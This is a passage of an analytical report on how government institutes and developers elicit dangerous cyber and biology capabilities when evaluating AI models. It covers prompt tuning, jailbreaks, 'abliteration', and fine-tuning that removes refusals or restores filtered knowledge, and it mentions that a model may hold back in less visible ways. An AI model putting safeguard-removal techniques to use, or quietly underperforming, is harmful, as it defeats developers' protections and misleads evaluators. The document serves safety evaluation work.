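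Evaluators can also fix the budget and let the setup vary. In an example from AI 800-2 that dcod.ch reports, an agent may use up to 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). This limit stops one model from outscoring another just by using more computation. But a threat actor doesn't have to observe the limit, so a budget that makes a comparison fair may be too small to show what a model can do. The comparison in the second row of the table is also unfair if evaluators spend a week tuning model B and only an afternoon tuning model A.

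The choice of setup sometimes makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few questions. Epoch says prompts typically have little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks, so a jump as large as model B's would be unusual there. However, a score that stays the same across many prompts may still rise with fine-tuning.

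### The network's procedure for elicitation

The network wrote its document for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It lists assessing a model's cyber misuse risk as one possible purpose of testing. But it excludes safeguard testing, assessments that require domain experts, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out tasks. Many of the tests that most closely resemble real misuse are therefore out of scope. The document also leaves most advice on agents, including scaffold design, to other documents such as AI 800-2.

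The network defines capability elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after it has been trained". Fine-tuning would fit that definition, but all the methods the network goes on to describe leave the model's parameters alone. The procedure has five main steps:

1. Divide the test questions into three sets that do not overlap: an exploratory set of about two to five questions, a tuning set with 70–80% of the total, and an evaluation set with 20–30%.
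2. Try the model by hand on the exploratory set and study how it behaves.
3. Adjust the prompts, format and settings on the tuning set, either by hand or with another language model's help. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
4. Choose a final configuration and run it on the evaluation set, which nobody should have looked at during tuning.
5. Keep a record of the settings that were tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

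The separate evaluation set serves the same purpose as the separate test set in AI 800-1's cyber appendix. The network calls failing to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This protection makes the final score less precise. A 600-question benchmark, the size of DualChem, might have 5 questions for exploration, 445 for tuning and 150 for the final test. The usual 95% margin of error for a score $p$ on $n$ questions is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a model that scores 67%, that is roughly 4 points on all 600 questions but 8 points on 150. If the danger level were 73%, the model's score would be below it by more than the margin of error on the full set, but not on the final test. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, so evaluators with a large benchmark can keep more of it for the final test.

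The number of attempts can matter even more. The network notes that results depend on whether evaluators report an average or count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The Princeton University researchers point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. Suppose each model solves 30 of 100 tasks on an average attempt. With ten attempts per task, the first still solves 30. If the second has a 30% chance on every task, it solves about 97, because $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. A threat actor who can recognize a correct answer would get far more from the second model, but the average score would not show this.

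The way a model runs can also lower its score. An evaluator who hosts an open-weight model may use a compressed version or a faulty configuration without realizing it. The network suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

On refusals, the network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice and record any jailbreaks they tried. Evaluators can adjust prompts to reduce refusals and read transcripts to find the less obvious ones, but the network concedes that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. Evaluators with the right access have stronger options. They can test a helpful-only model or fine-tune the model to remove refusals. The network mentions neither method, although a test with safeguards "disabled" could include a helpful-only model.

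The network does not explain why it leaves out fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that third-party evaluators often have no way to train a closed model and, as the network acknowledges, many have limited resources. The access problem does not apply to open-weight models. The network also treats the interpretation of results as out of scope, so its document has no equivalent of AI 800-1's advice to account for what a better-resourced threat actor could achieve.

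### CAISI's part in the international document

CAISI clearly influenced the document. CAISI (2026) says it hosted network members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss best practices for automated evaluations. It says the preliminary consensus reflected many of its efforts, including AI 800-2. The network says its document builds most notably on AI 800-2, and the document bases three of its principles for protocols on that draft. The document also refers readers to a paper on transcript analysis that CAISI wrote with the UK's AI Security Institute.

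Other members also contributed. For example, the advice to split the data into three sets draws on the British institute's work. The United States is one of the network's ten members, and the document names no individual drafters, so readers cannot tell which passages CAISI wrote, if any. Evaluators can fairly describe the document as international guidance that CAISI helped to shape, but it is not a NIST publication or evidence that NIST has dropped fine-tuning from its advice.

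### Claims about a dangerous capability

Evaluators who follow either document can support a claim that a model has a dangerous capability if the model scores above the danger level. They must first rule out cheating and leaked answers, and show that the benchmark is a good measure of the capability.

A low score supports less. With a standard setup of the kind AI 800-2 describes, evaluators can report how the model performed under that setup and how it compared with others. The network's procedure supports a stronger claim, that the model stayed below the danger level after a documented effort to improve its prompts and settings. To claim that the model lacks the capability, evaluators need to know more. Let $A$ again be all the methods a threat actor could afford, and let $P$ be the methods in $A$ that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Then:

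$$\max_{e \in P} s(e) \leq \max_{e \in A} s(e)$$

Even a perfect search for prompts and settings finds only the model's best score without fine-tuning. This equals the best score a threat actor could get if the actor cannot fine-tune the model, or if fine-tuning would not raise that score. Evaluators cannot establish either condition with the network's procedure, so they need other evidence or a narrower claim. For example, they could report that the model scored 60 with tuned prompts and its safeguards off, that they did not fine-tune it, and that the result does not cover threat actors who could.

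## Whether CAISI fine-tunes the models it tests

There is no known published case of CAISI fine-tuning a model to bring out its dangerous capabilities before testing it. CAISI states in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, that it did not test versions modified to remove refusals. Its other published accounts describe prompts, tools and budgets but do not mention fine-tuning.

The lack of any public mention of fine-tuning does not rule it out, particularly in unpublished work. NIST says CAISI conducts evaluations with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. Classified tests may use methods that are never made public.

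The table marks each kind of fine-tuning as done, stated as not done, or not mentioned. The last row is a British study, included because it covers two of the same models.

| Model and publication date | How the evaluators ran it | Refusal-removing fine-tuning | Capability fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Closed model, early access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
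| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Closed model, early access | Not mentioned in the general methods | Not mentioned in the general methods |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | CAISI ran the weights | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not stated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CAISI ran the weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
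| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI ran the weights | Stated as not done | Not mentioned |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosting not described; weights not yet public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| British comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | Not through the developers' own services | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name |

### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, ran its early tests jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They first ran their tests on a development set, used the results to correct prompts and environments that were limiting the model's performance, and then ran the full evaluation.

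Both institutes used a simple scaffold called a ReAct loop, in which the model reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The model's tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for cyber tasks, a decompiler. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, US AISI gave the model ten attempts per challenge and 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference within measurement error. UK AISI used 47 challenges of its own choosing. The model solved 90% of those at the level of a technical non-expert and 36% of those at the level of someone with one to three years in cybersecurity.

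The institutes did some useful work on elicitation but reported no evidence about the effect of training. US AISI found that halving the limit to 50 messages lowered the Cybench success rate by less than 1%, so a longer limit would probably have added little. In its biology tests, Python tools significantly improved the model's answers about DNA and protein sequences but had no clear effect on its answers about cloning. UK AISI found that repairing two software faults in its agent raised the scores, and noted that it had tried only one agent design.

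They acknowledged that real-world users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance, and that longer tests with more resources and more agent designs would support firmer conclusions.

US AISI also had access to an unreleased, helpful-only version of the same Claude model. It used this version to grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might have refused, but it does not describe running the capability tests on it. Refusals probably mattered little in the biology tests, which covered ordinary laboratory research rather than weapons. But the helpful-only version would have been the obvious choice for a test of weapons knowledge.

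The o1 test shows more clearly what training could have added. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received an early version of OpenAI's model that did not have all the safeguards planned for release and often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The evaluators rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. With those changes, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On UK AISI's easier tasks, however, it solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best comparison model.

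The institutes cautioned that a version of o1 "better optimized for tool use" might score higher on many of the tests. A developer would normally achieve that through more training. The institutes used a scaffold to work around a weakness that fine-tuning might have fixed, so their scores are weaker evidence of what a later version of o1 could do. They also warned that their error bars did not reflect how results might change with a different agent design.

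Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the o1 tests and advised on the model's strengths and limits. Experts can often tell from a transcript whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge or mishandled a tool. This helps evaluators decide whether to try fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would raise the score.

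### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

Starting in 2025, CAISI published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. Because the weights were public, CAISI had the access it needed to fine-tune them. If it did not, the reason could be time, cost or the purpose of the test. For closed models, lack of access could also be a reason.

In September 2025, CAISI announced results for three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself rather than using the company's service. CAISI's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it also omits budgets and the scaffold, so the full technical report is a better place to check whether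 CAISI fine-tuned the models.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, followed in December. CAISI found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40% of Cybench, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. CAISI refers readers to its earlier DeepSeek report for the method.

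CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across five domains, CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading US models.

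CAISI's agents on this benchmark had a budget of 1 million weighted tokens. Let $O$ be the tokens the model writes, $U$ the unique tokens it reads, and $I$ all the tokens it reads, including repeats. The weighted total is:

$$W = O + 0.23U + 0.02I$$

Repeats matter because an agent's software typically resends it the whole history of the task at each step. In a hypothetical case, an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, or 20 million counting repeats. Its weighted total is 930,000, just within the budget. The formula covers the computation a model uses while working on a task. A threat actor who fine-tunes a model pays for the training separately and can then reuse the trained model on every task.

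To estimate how far one model trails another, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model $i$ a single ability level $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On its rescaled ability scale, CAISI estimated V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. Each estimate had a margin of error of 28 points. The equation has no term for elicitation, so that margin does not cover what fine-tuning might add. A fine-tuned copy of V4 Pro would count as a separate model with its own ability level.

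CAISI says it held budgets and scaffolds constant across models to make the results comparable. This may be why it did not fine-tune them, though CAISI does not say so. Fine-tuning the US models in the same way as V4 Pro would have required the US developers' help. CAISI's eight-month estimate therefore compares the models as released, and does not measure the maximum capability an attacker could get from V4 Pro.

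### GLM-5.2 and the meaning of "maximal capabilities"

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains what the evaluators did with safeguards more clearly than the other reports do. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its report 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. CAISI reproduced two of the developer's scores to check that compression had not significantly worsened the model's performance.

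CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards (software around the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests) from model-level safeguards (refusals trained into the model itself). For the capability tests, CAISI had the US models' system-level safeguards turned off "to reduce refusals and enable measurement of maximal capabilities". All the models, including GLM-5.2, kept their model-level safeguards, and CAISI says it tested no versions with these removed or "abliterated". Abliteration suppresses a model's refusals by directly editing its internal workings, usually without training it on new examples.

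So CAISI used "maximal capabilities" to mean the most it could measure with the outer filters off and the trained refusals still in place. This is less than the January 2025 draft of AI 800-1 recommends. A developer could cite CAISI's practice to justify running the weights itself, checking the setup against published scores, and turning off outer filters, but it could not cite this report as an example of fine-tuning.

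Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 to remove its remaining refusals would probably not have raised its main cyber score much. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available milestones, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI separately checked for refusals on ten ExploitBench tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused, though it may still have held back in less visible ways. Capability fine-tuning might have raised the score, but CAISI does not report trying it.

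GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious requests, and CAISI tried public jailbreaks on those. CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on misuse because they measure what someone could obtain "through prompting alone". The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed and useful. But when UK AISI jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the model's accuracy on a set of science questions barely changed, from 60.6% to 60.1%. Jailbreaks can therefore substitute for fine-tuning that removes refusals in some models but not others. An evaluator who relies on a jailbreak should check whether it has made the model less capable.

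The evidence is weaker for biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. Its other science tests covered general knowledge and reasoning. The report therefore doesn't show whether the model could help make a biological weapon, before or after fine-tuning.

CAISI adapted its prompts to Z.ai's model in one area, mathematics. It used Z.ai's own prompt for those problems and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A standard setup could understate the model's cyber ability in the same way.

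### Kimi K3 before and after the release of its weights

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the planned date for the weights.

The evaluators probably could not fine-tune K3 at that point. Its weights were not yet public, so Moonshot would have had to share them privately or train the model on the evaluators' behalf, and the evaluators describe neither arrangement. They say only that K3's "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of cyber tests. UK AISI also wrote that month that it intended to test K3 the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public, which suggests that it did not have them.

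The evaluators used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. They gave K3 ten attempts at the network, each with up to 100 million tokens. They turned off system-level safeguards for the US models, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

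| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model gained full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's news report on the assessment, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is the source for the average ExploitBench score for US models and for GLM-5.2's failure to gain full code execution. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is about three points higher here than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The evaluators do not explain the difference, so K3's score is not safely comparable with figures from the earlier report.

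The lack of fine-tuning affects some of these results more than others. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so the evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Fine-tuning could not overturn that finding, because the unmodified model already succeeded. The finding is limited in other ways, though, since the network had no defenders and had been built with a path for the attacker.

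The conclusion that K3 cannot gain full code execution is less certain. K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, its true success rate would be below about 7%, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to K3 as the evaluators ran it, and not to a version trained on working exploits.

Such training might help K3 in particular. US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 is strong on general benchmarks but weaker at cyberattacks, because Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests and its models' outputs would therefore contain few examples of such attacks. This is speculation based on an unproven accusation. But if K3 did poorly because its training data lacked examples of attacks, someone who had such examples could fine-tune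 K3 on them. An evaluator could test this by fine-tuning K3 on tasks similar to those in ExploitBench and running the benchmark again.

Moonshot later released the weights, so evaluators no longer needed its cooperation to fine-tune K3. TechInformed reports that the license lets people use, modify and distribute the model. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running or training it takes far more hardware than most people own.

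It is unclear whether either institute tested the weights after their release. CAISI and UK AISI updated their assessment on 12 August, but the updated version still described the weight release as planned and included no test that required the weights. NIST's page for the center features the GLM-5.2 report and no later test of K3, but it doesn't feature the July assessment of K3 either, so it is a poor guide to what CAISI has done. According to the Associated Press, CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November. There may be a follow-up test that neither institute has made public.

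Until one appears, the July assessment is best cited as a test of K3 from before anyone outside Moonshot could readily modify it. The evaluators called it preliminary. Their finding that K3 performs "significantly below" the leading US models applies to the version they tested, and not necessarily to the modified versions people can now make.

### The British estimate of how far open models trail

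Also in July, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a broader comparison of open and closed models. It estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. In tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI measures this lag because defenders can use it to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

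AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, but AISI got around this by repeating them a few times. Refusals were not a serious obstacle for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench either.

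AISI says that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, because it did not pursue specific elicitation or optimizations that could have improved their performance. AISI does not mention fine-tuning or define elicitation here, but the statement would cover fine-tuning if AISI counts it as elicitation, as NIST does in AI 800-1's cyber appendix.

A higher score for an open model means a shorter lag. Let $t_0$ be the date of an open model's release, $S$ its score, and $F(t)$ the best score of any closed model released by date $t$. The lag is the time since closed models first reached the same score:

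$$L = t_0 - F^{-1}(S)$$

Suppose fine-tuning would add $d$ points to the open model's score, and the best closed score rises by $g$ points a month. Suppose also that a threat actor needs $w$ months after the release to do the training. The lag that matters to a defender is then roughly:

$$L' = L - \frac{d}{g} + w$$

Fine-tuning shortens defenders' time to prepare only if it gains more months of progress than it takes to carry out. In a hypothetical case, AISI measures a lag of four months, and the best closed model's score rises by three points a month. If fine-tuning adds six points, or two months of progress, the lag falls to two months. If the training takes a month, defenders have three months to prepare.

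AISI gives no measurement to support the word "slightly". It did repeat the tests on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times its usual limit. Each open model still matched the same closed models, which is good evidence that the estimate does not depend on the token budget. But a larger budget does not change a model's parameters, so the check does not show what training would add.

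If better prompts or scaffolds would also have raised the closed models' scores, an open model's score would match that of an older closed model, and the true lag would be longer. AISI's warning concerns only the open models. The estimated lag could therefore be too long or too short, although outsiders can fine-tune open models much more freely than closed ones.

The choice of tests also affects the estimate. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind across five domains, while AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found cyber abilities similar to those of a model released four months earlier, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. This agreement supports the estimate for the model as Z.ai released it, but neither institute reports fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so both could have missed the same gains from fine-tuning.

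## Deciding when fine-tuning is needed: open weights, fine-tuning services and closed models

CAISI has published no example of fine-tuning for other evaluators to copy, so they must decide for themselves when it is worth doing. That depends mainly on what a threat actor could do with the model. The actor might query the model, train it through the developer's fine-tuning service, download its weights or steal them. In its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) described a similar range, from fully closed models, through "API access for fine tuning", to published weights, and warned against treating all open models alike.

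### What each level of access allows

Someone who can only query a closed model cannot change its parameters. They can improve their prompts, build a scaffold, paste in reference material and try jailbreaks. They still face all the developer's defenses: the model's trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and the power to suspend a user or withdraw the model. Evaluators don't need capability fine-tuning to imitate this actor, but they need to know what the actor would get if a jailbreak worked. Testing a helpful-only model, or fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, shows this better than trying a handful of known jailbreaks, because people keep finding new ones.

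With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the resulting model. The customer never holds the weights but could attempt either kind of fine-tuning, so the evaluation should include both. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, describes how developers can protect such services. They can screen the data that customers submit, add training data that reinforces safe behavior, monitor the trained model, and shut it down.

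Evaluators would learn most by fine-tuning through the service under the same limits as a customer, then repeating the training without the data screening. The first score measures what an actor could get from the service as it operates, and the second measures what they could get if the screening failed. If the scores differ widely, the developer is relying heavily on its screening and should test the screening separately. NTIA's illustrative list of government responses includes controls on fine-tuning with biological or chemical data.

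Someone who downloads the weights can do both kinds of training as often as they like. The developer's filters and monitoring do not apply to a copy running on someone else's computer, and license terms work only if users follow them. The copy still has its trained refusals, but NTIA warns that users can remove safeguards through fine-tuning and then distribute the altered model freely.

Because of this sharing, a lone novice who can't fine-tune a model can still download a version that someone more skilled has trained. Evaluators therefore can't leave fine-tuning out of their tests of an open-weight model just because the actor in the developer's threat profile lacks technical skill. Some obstacles remain, including the cost of hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3 and the difficulty of obtaining materials for a weapon. The model may also lack knowledge that its developer kept out of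 the training data. Evaluators should imitate both kinds of fine-tuning for open-weight models, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical options as someone who downloads public weights. Few actors could steal a well-protected model, but those who could would probably have the money and staff to train it extensively, so evaluators should assume a large training budget when theft is the threat. NIST also tells developers to consider insiders, who might already have access to a helpful-only model and so would not need to remove refusals.

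A developer with strong security still has reason to do capability fine-tuning, because it needs to know how dangerous a stolen model could become in order to decide how much security is enough. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and security against theft mainly affects the likelihood. NIST advises developers to build a model that relies on confidentiality only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access. If they learn that this risk has risen, NIST advises them to adjust or halt development until they have it under control. A fine-tuning test would help a developer judge whether its model relies on confidentiality.

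### Why open weights are the strongest case

According to NTIA, when a model's weights are published, people can customize the model in ways the developer did not plan, the developer loses control over its use, and users can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot easily monitor them. Customizing a model takes far less money, computing power and technical knowledge than training a new one, and NTIA expected that difference to grow.

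A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. A hosting platform can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to prevent any single party from controlling distribution.

Some threat actors may also have better training data than evaluators. NTIA suggests that fine-tuning for cyberattacks could most help groups that attack often enough to have "rich training data and experimentation environments". Evaluators who fine-tune a model on public hacking exercises may therefore underestimate what an experienced criminal group could achieve with records of its own attacks.

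Time works against the developer as well. Let $A_t$ be the set of methods that threat actors could afford $t$ months after a model's release. Published methods rarely disappear and computing tends to get cheaper, so $A_t$ usually grows, and with it the best score that anyone can get from the same weights:

$$\max_{e \in A_0} s(e) \leq \max_{e \in A_t} s(e)$$

If someone finds a better way to draw out a closed model's dangerous capabilities, the developer can retrain the model, tighten its filters or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the new method still works on every copy of the old one.

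A margin of safety can cover part of this future improvement. NIST suggests that developers leave a buffer for what threat actors may learn after release about misusing or augmenting a model, and a larger buffer when the risk is more severe or less certain. If evaluators have tried the set of methods $E$, and $m$ is the buffer in points, the model passes only if:

$$\max_{e \in E} s(e) + m < T$$

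In the invented chemistry case, the score of 60 with prompts and tools would pass with a buffer of 5 points, although fine-tuning would have added 15. The buffer has to cover improvements only until better models are available, because threat actors will then lose interest in the old one.

NIST also suggests releasing a model in stages. A developer can first offer it through an API to understand its effects, or start with a limited audience, such as cybersecurity professionals who can fix software flaws. NIST says that once weights are widely available, options to roll back the model or prevent further sharing and modification are "severely limited".

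Offering a model through an API before publishing its weights provides useful evidence, but mostly about what people can do by prompting it. Unless the developer also offers a fine-tuning service, months without serious misuse provide almost no evidence about what people could do by training the model. The developer should therefore run the fine-tuning tests before it publishes the weights, while the results can still change its decision.

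NTIA saw a similar problem for policymakers, who might not get evidence that would justify restricting a model until after its release. It recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. NTIA did not mention fine-tuning in that recommendation, but its account of what users can do with open weights is a good argument for including fine-tuning in those tests.

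In a July 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it favored monitoring the risks instead. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had called for the report. NTIA's findings about what models could do in 2024 are now out of date, but its reasoning about control and access does not depend on them.

### The marginal-risk objection

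Supporters of open models can object that a high score after fine-tuning may be weak evidence that a release is dangerous. If a new open-weight model exceeds the danger level after fine-tuning, a threat actor who could carry out that training could probably do the same with an existing open-weight model. If the older model would then perform just as well, the new release adds nothing to what the actor can do, and delaying it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model without making anyone safer.

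The objection is especially strong for capability fine-tuning, because the training data may contribute more to the score than the model does. If any competent model could exceed the danger level after training on the same expert-written examples, the examples are scarcer than the models that could use them. Keeping the examples secret would then do more good than preventing the release of one more model.

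Both government documents accept the principle behind this objection. NIST limited AI 800-1 to marginal risk, and NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open weights already in circulation. The last comparison supports the objection most directly, since nobody can "un-release" the older models. SIIA endorsed this framework, quoting NTIA's view that it helps keep restrictions on open models from being "unduly stricter" than those on comparable systems.

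However, the objection assumes that the older model would do as well as the new one after the same training, which evaluators can test only by training both. Neither NIST nor NTIA says so, and this is an inference from what marginal risk means. If $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{old}}$ are the methods that a threat actor could use on each model, the added capability is:

$$\Delta = \max_{e \in A_{\text{new}}} s_{\text{new}}(e) - \max_{e \in A_{\text{old}}} s_{\text{old}}(e)$$

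Two invented cases show why the baseline matters. The danger level is again 70, and both models have open weights.

| | New model, prompts only | New model, fine-tuned | Old model, prompts only | Old model, fine-tuned | Added capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60 | 75 | 58 | 74 | 1 point |
| Case 2 | 60 | 75 | 58 | 63 | 12 points |

Evaluators who used only prompts would see a 2-point difference in both cases and might dismiss the new model as a minor improvement. If they fine-tuned only the new model, they would see a 17-point difference in both cases and might raise a false alarm in case 1. Fine-tuning both models shows that the old model was already past the danger level in case 1, so the objection holds there. In case 2 the objection fails because the new model would give threat actors a capability they did not have.

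The comparison also depends on who is using the models. For example, a new closed model might reach 72 with prompts alone, while the old open-weight model reaches 58 with prompts and 74 after fine-tuning. A group that can fine-tune models gains nothing from the new one, but a novice without that ability gains 14 points, unless someone has already shared a fine-tuned copy of the old model. A developer of a closed model should therefore compare it with fine-tuned open-weight models, even if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the closed model.

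Two models can reach the same score with different amounts of effort. NIST asks developers to consider whether a model would reduce the cost of malicious activity or increase its scale. If the new model passes the danger level after a day of training on public data, while the old one needs months of work and an expensive private dataset, the new model adds risk even if their final scores are equal. Evaluators should compare how much training each model needs to reach the danger level, as well as the highest score it reaches.

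NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. One reason is that small increases can accumulate. If five successive releases each score 3 points higher than the one before, together they add 15 points. Evaluators could guard against this by comparing each new model with a fixed older model as well as the most recent one. Fine-tuning a baseline adds to the cost of the first evaluation, but later evaluations can reuse the result as long as the training methods and data stay the same.

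### How much training a filtered model withstood

Any such comparison needs to state the training budget, meaning the data, computation and effort that went into the fine-tuning. An experiment on filtered training data shows how much the budget can affect the conclusion. NIST warns that someone with a model's weights can train it on the material its developer filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that training models built on filtered data could withstand.

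The researchers, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the most heavily filtered model, they used a list of terms related to biological threats to remove about 8% of the documents from the main training stage and 9% from a shorter final stage. For a more lightly filtered model, they used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

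O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they used two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. For the other, they scored each possible answer to 1,076 questions separately, so the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

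O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing knowledge to the filtered models. They trained them on 24,453 documents on related subjects for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters), covering about 300 million tokens. The runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models showed "substantial resistance" throughout, which does not mean they learned nothing. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, have typically failed within a few hundred steps. The team reported a more than tenfold improvement over those safeguards.

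If a model's biology score stays low after fine-tuning, readers need to know how many steps it was trained for to interpret the result. After 50 steps, even a weak safeguard might still be hiding the model's knowledge. After 1,000 steps, most of the earlier safeguards would probably have failed, so a low score is better evidence that the knowledge is missing. A low score after 10,000 steps would show about as much resistance as the experiment did.

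For a given method and dataset, let $b^*$ be the smallest training budget that brings the model to the danger level. If an evaluator uses a budget of $b$ and the model doesn't reach that level, the evaluator has shown only that $b^* > b$. The evaluator can conclude that a threat actor with a budget of up to $B$ would also fail only if $b \geq B$ and the actor has no better method or data.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps would match a real threat actor's budget. They say that 10,000 steps is not large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Data on real weapons might be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much effort it would take to build a dataset good enough to restore the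 missing skill. A threat actor with private data could therefore restore a skill that an evaluator with a large computing budget could not.

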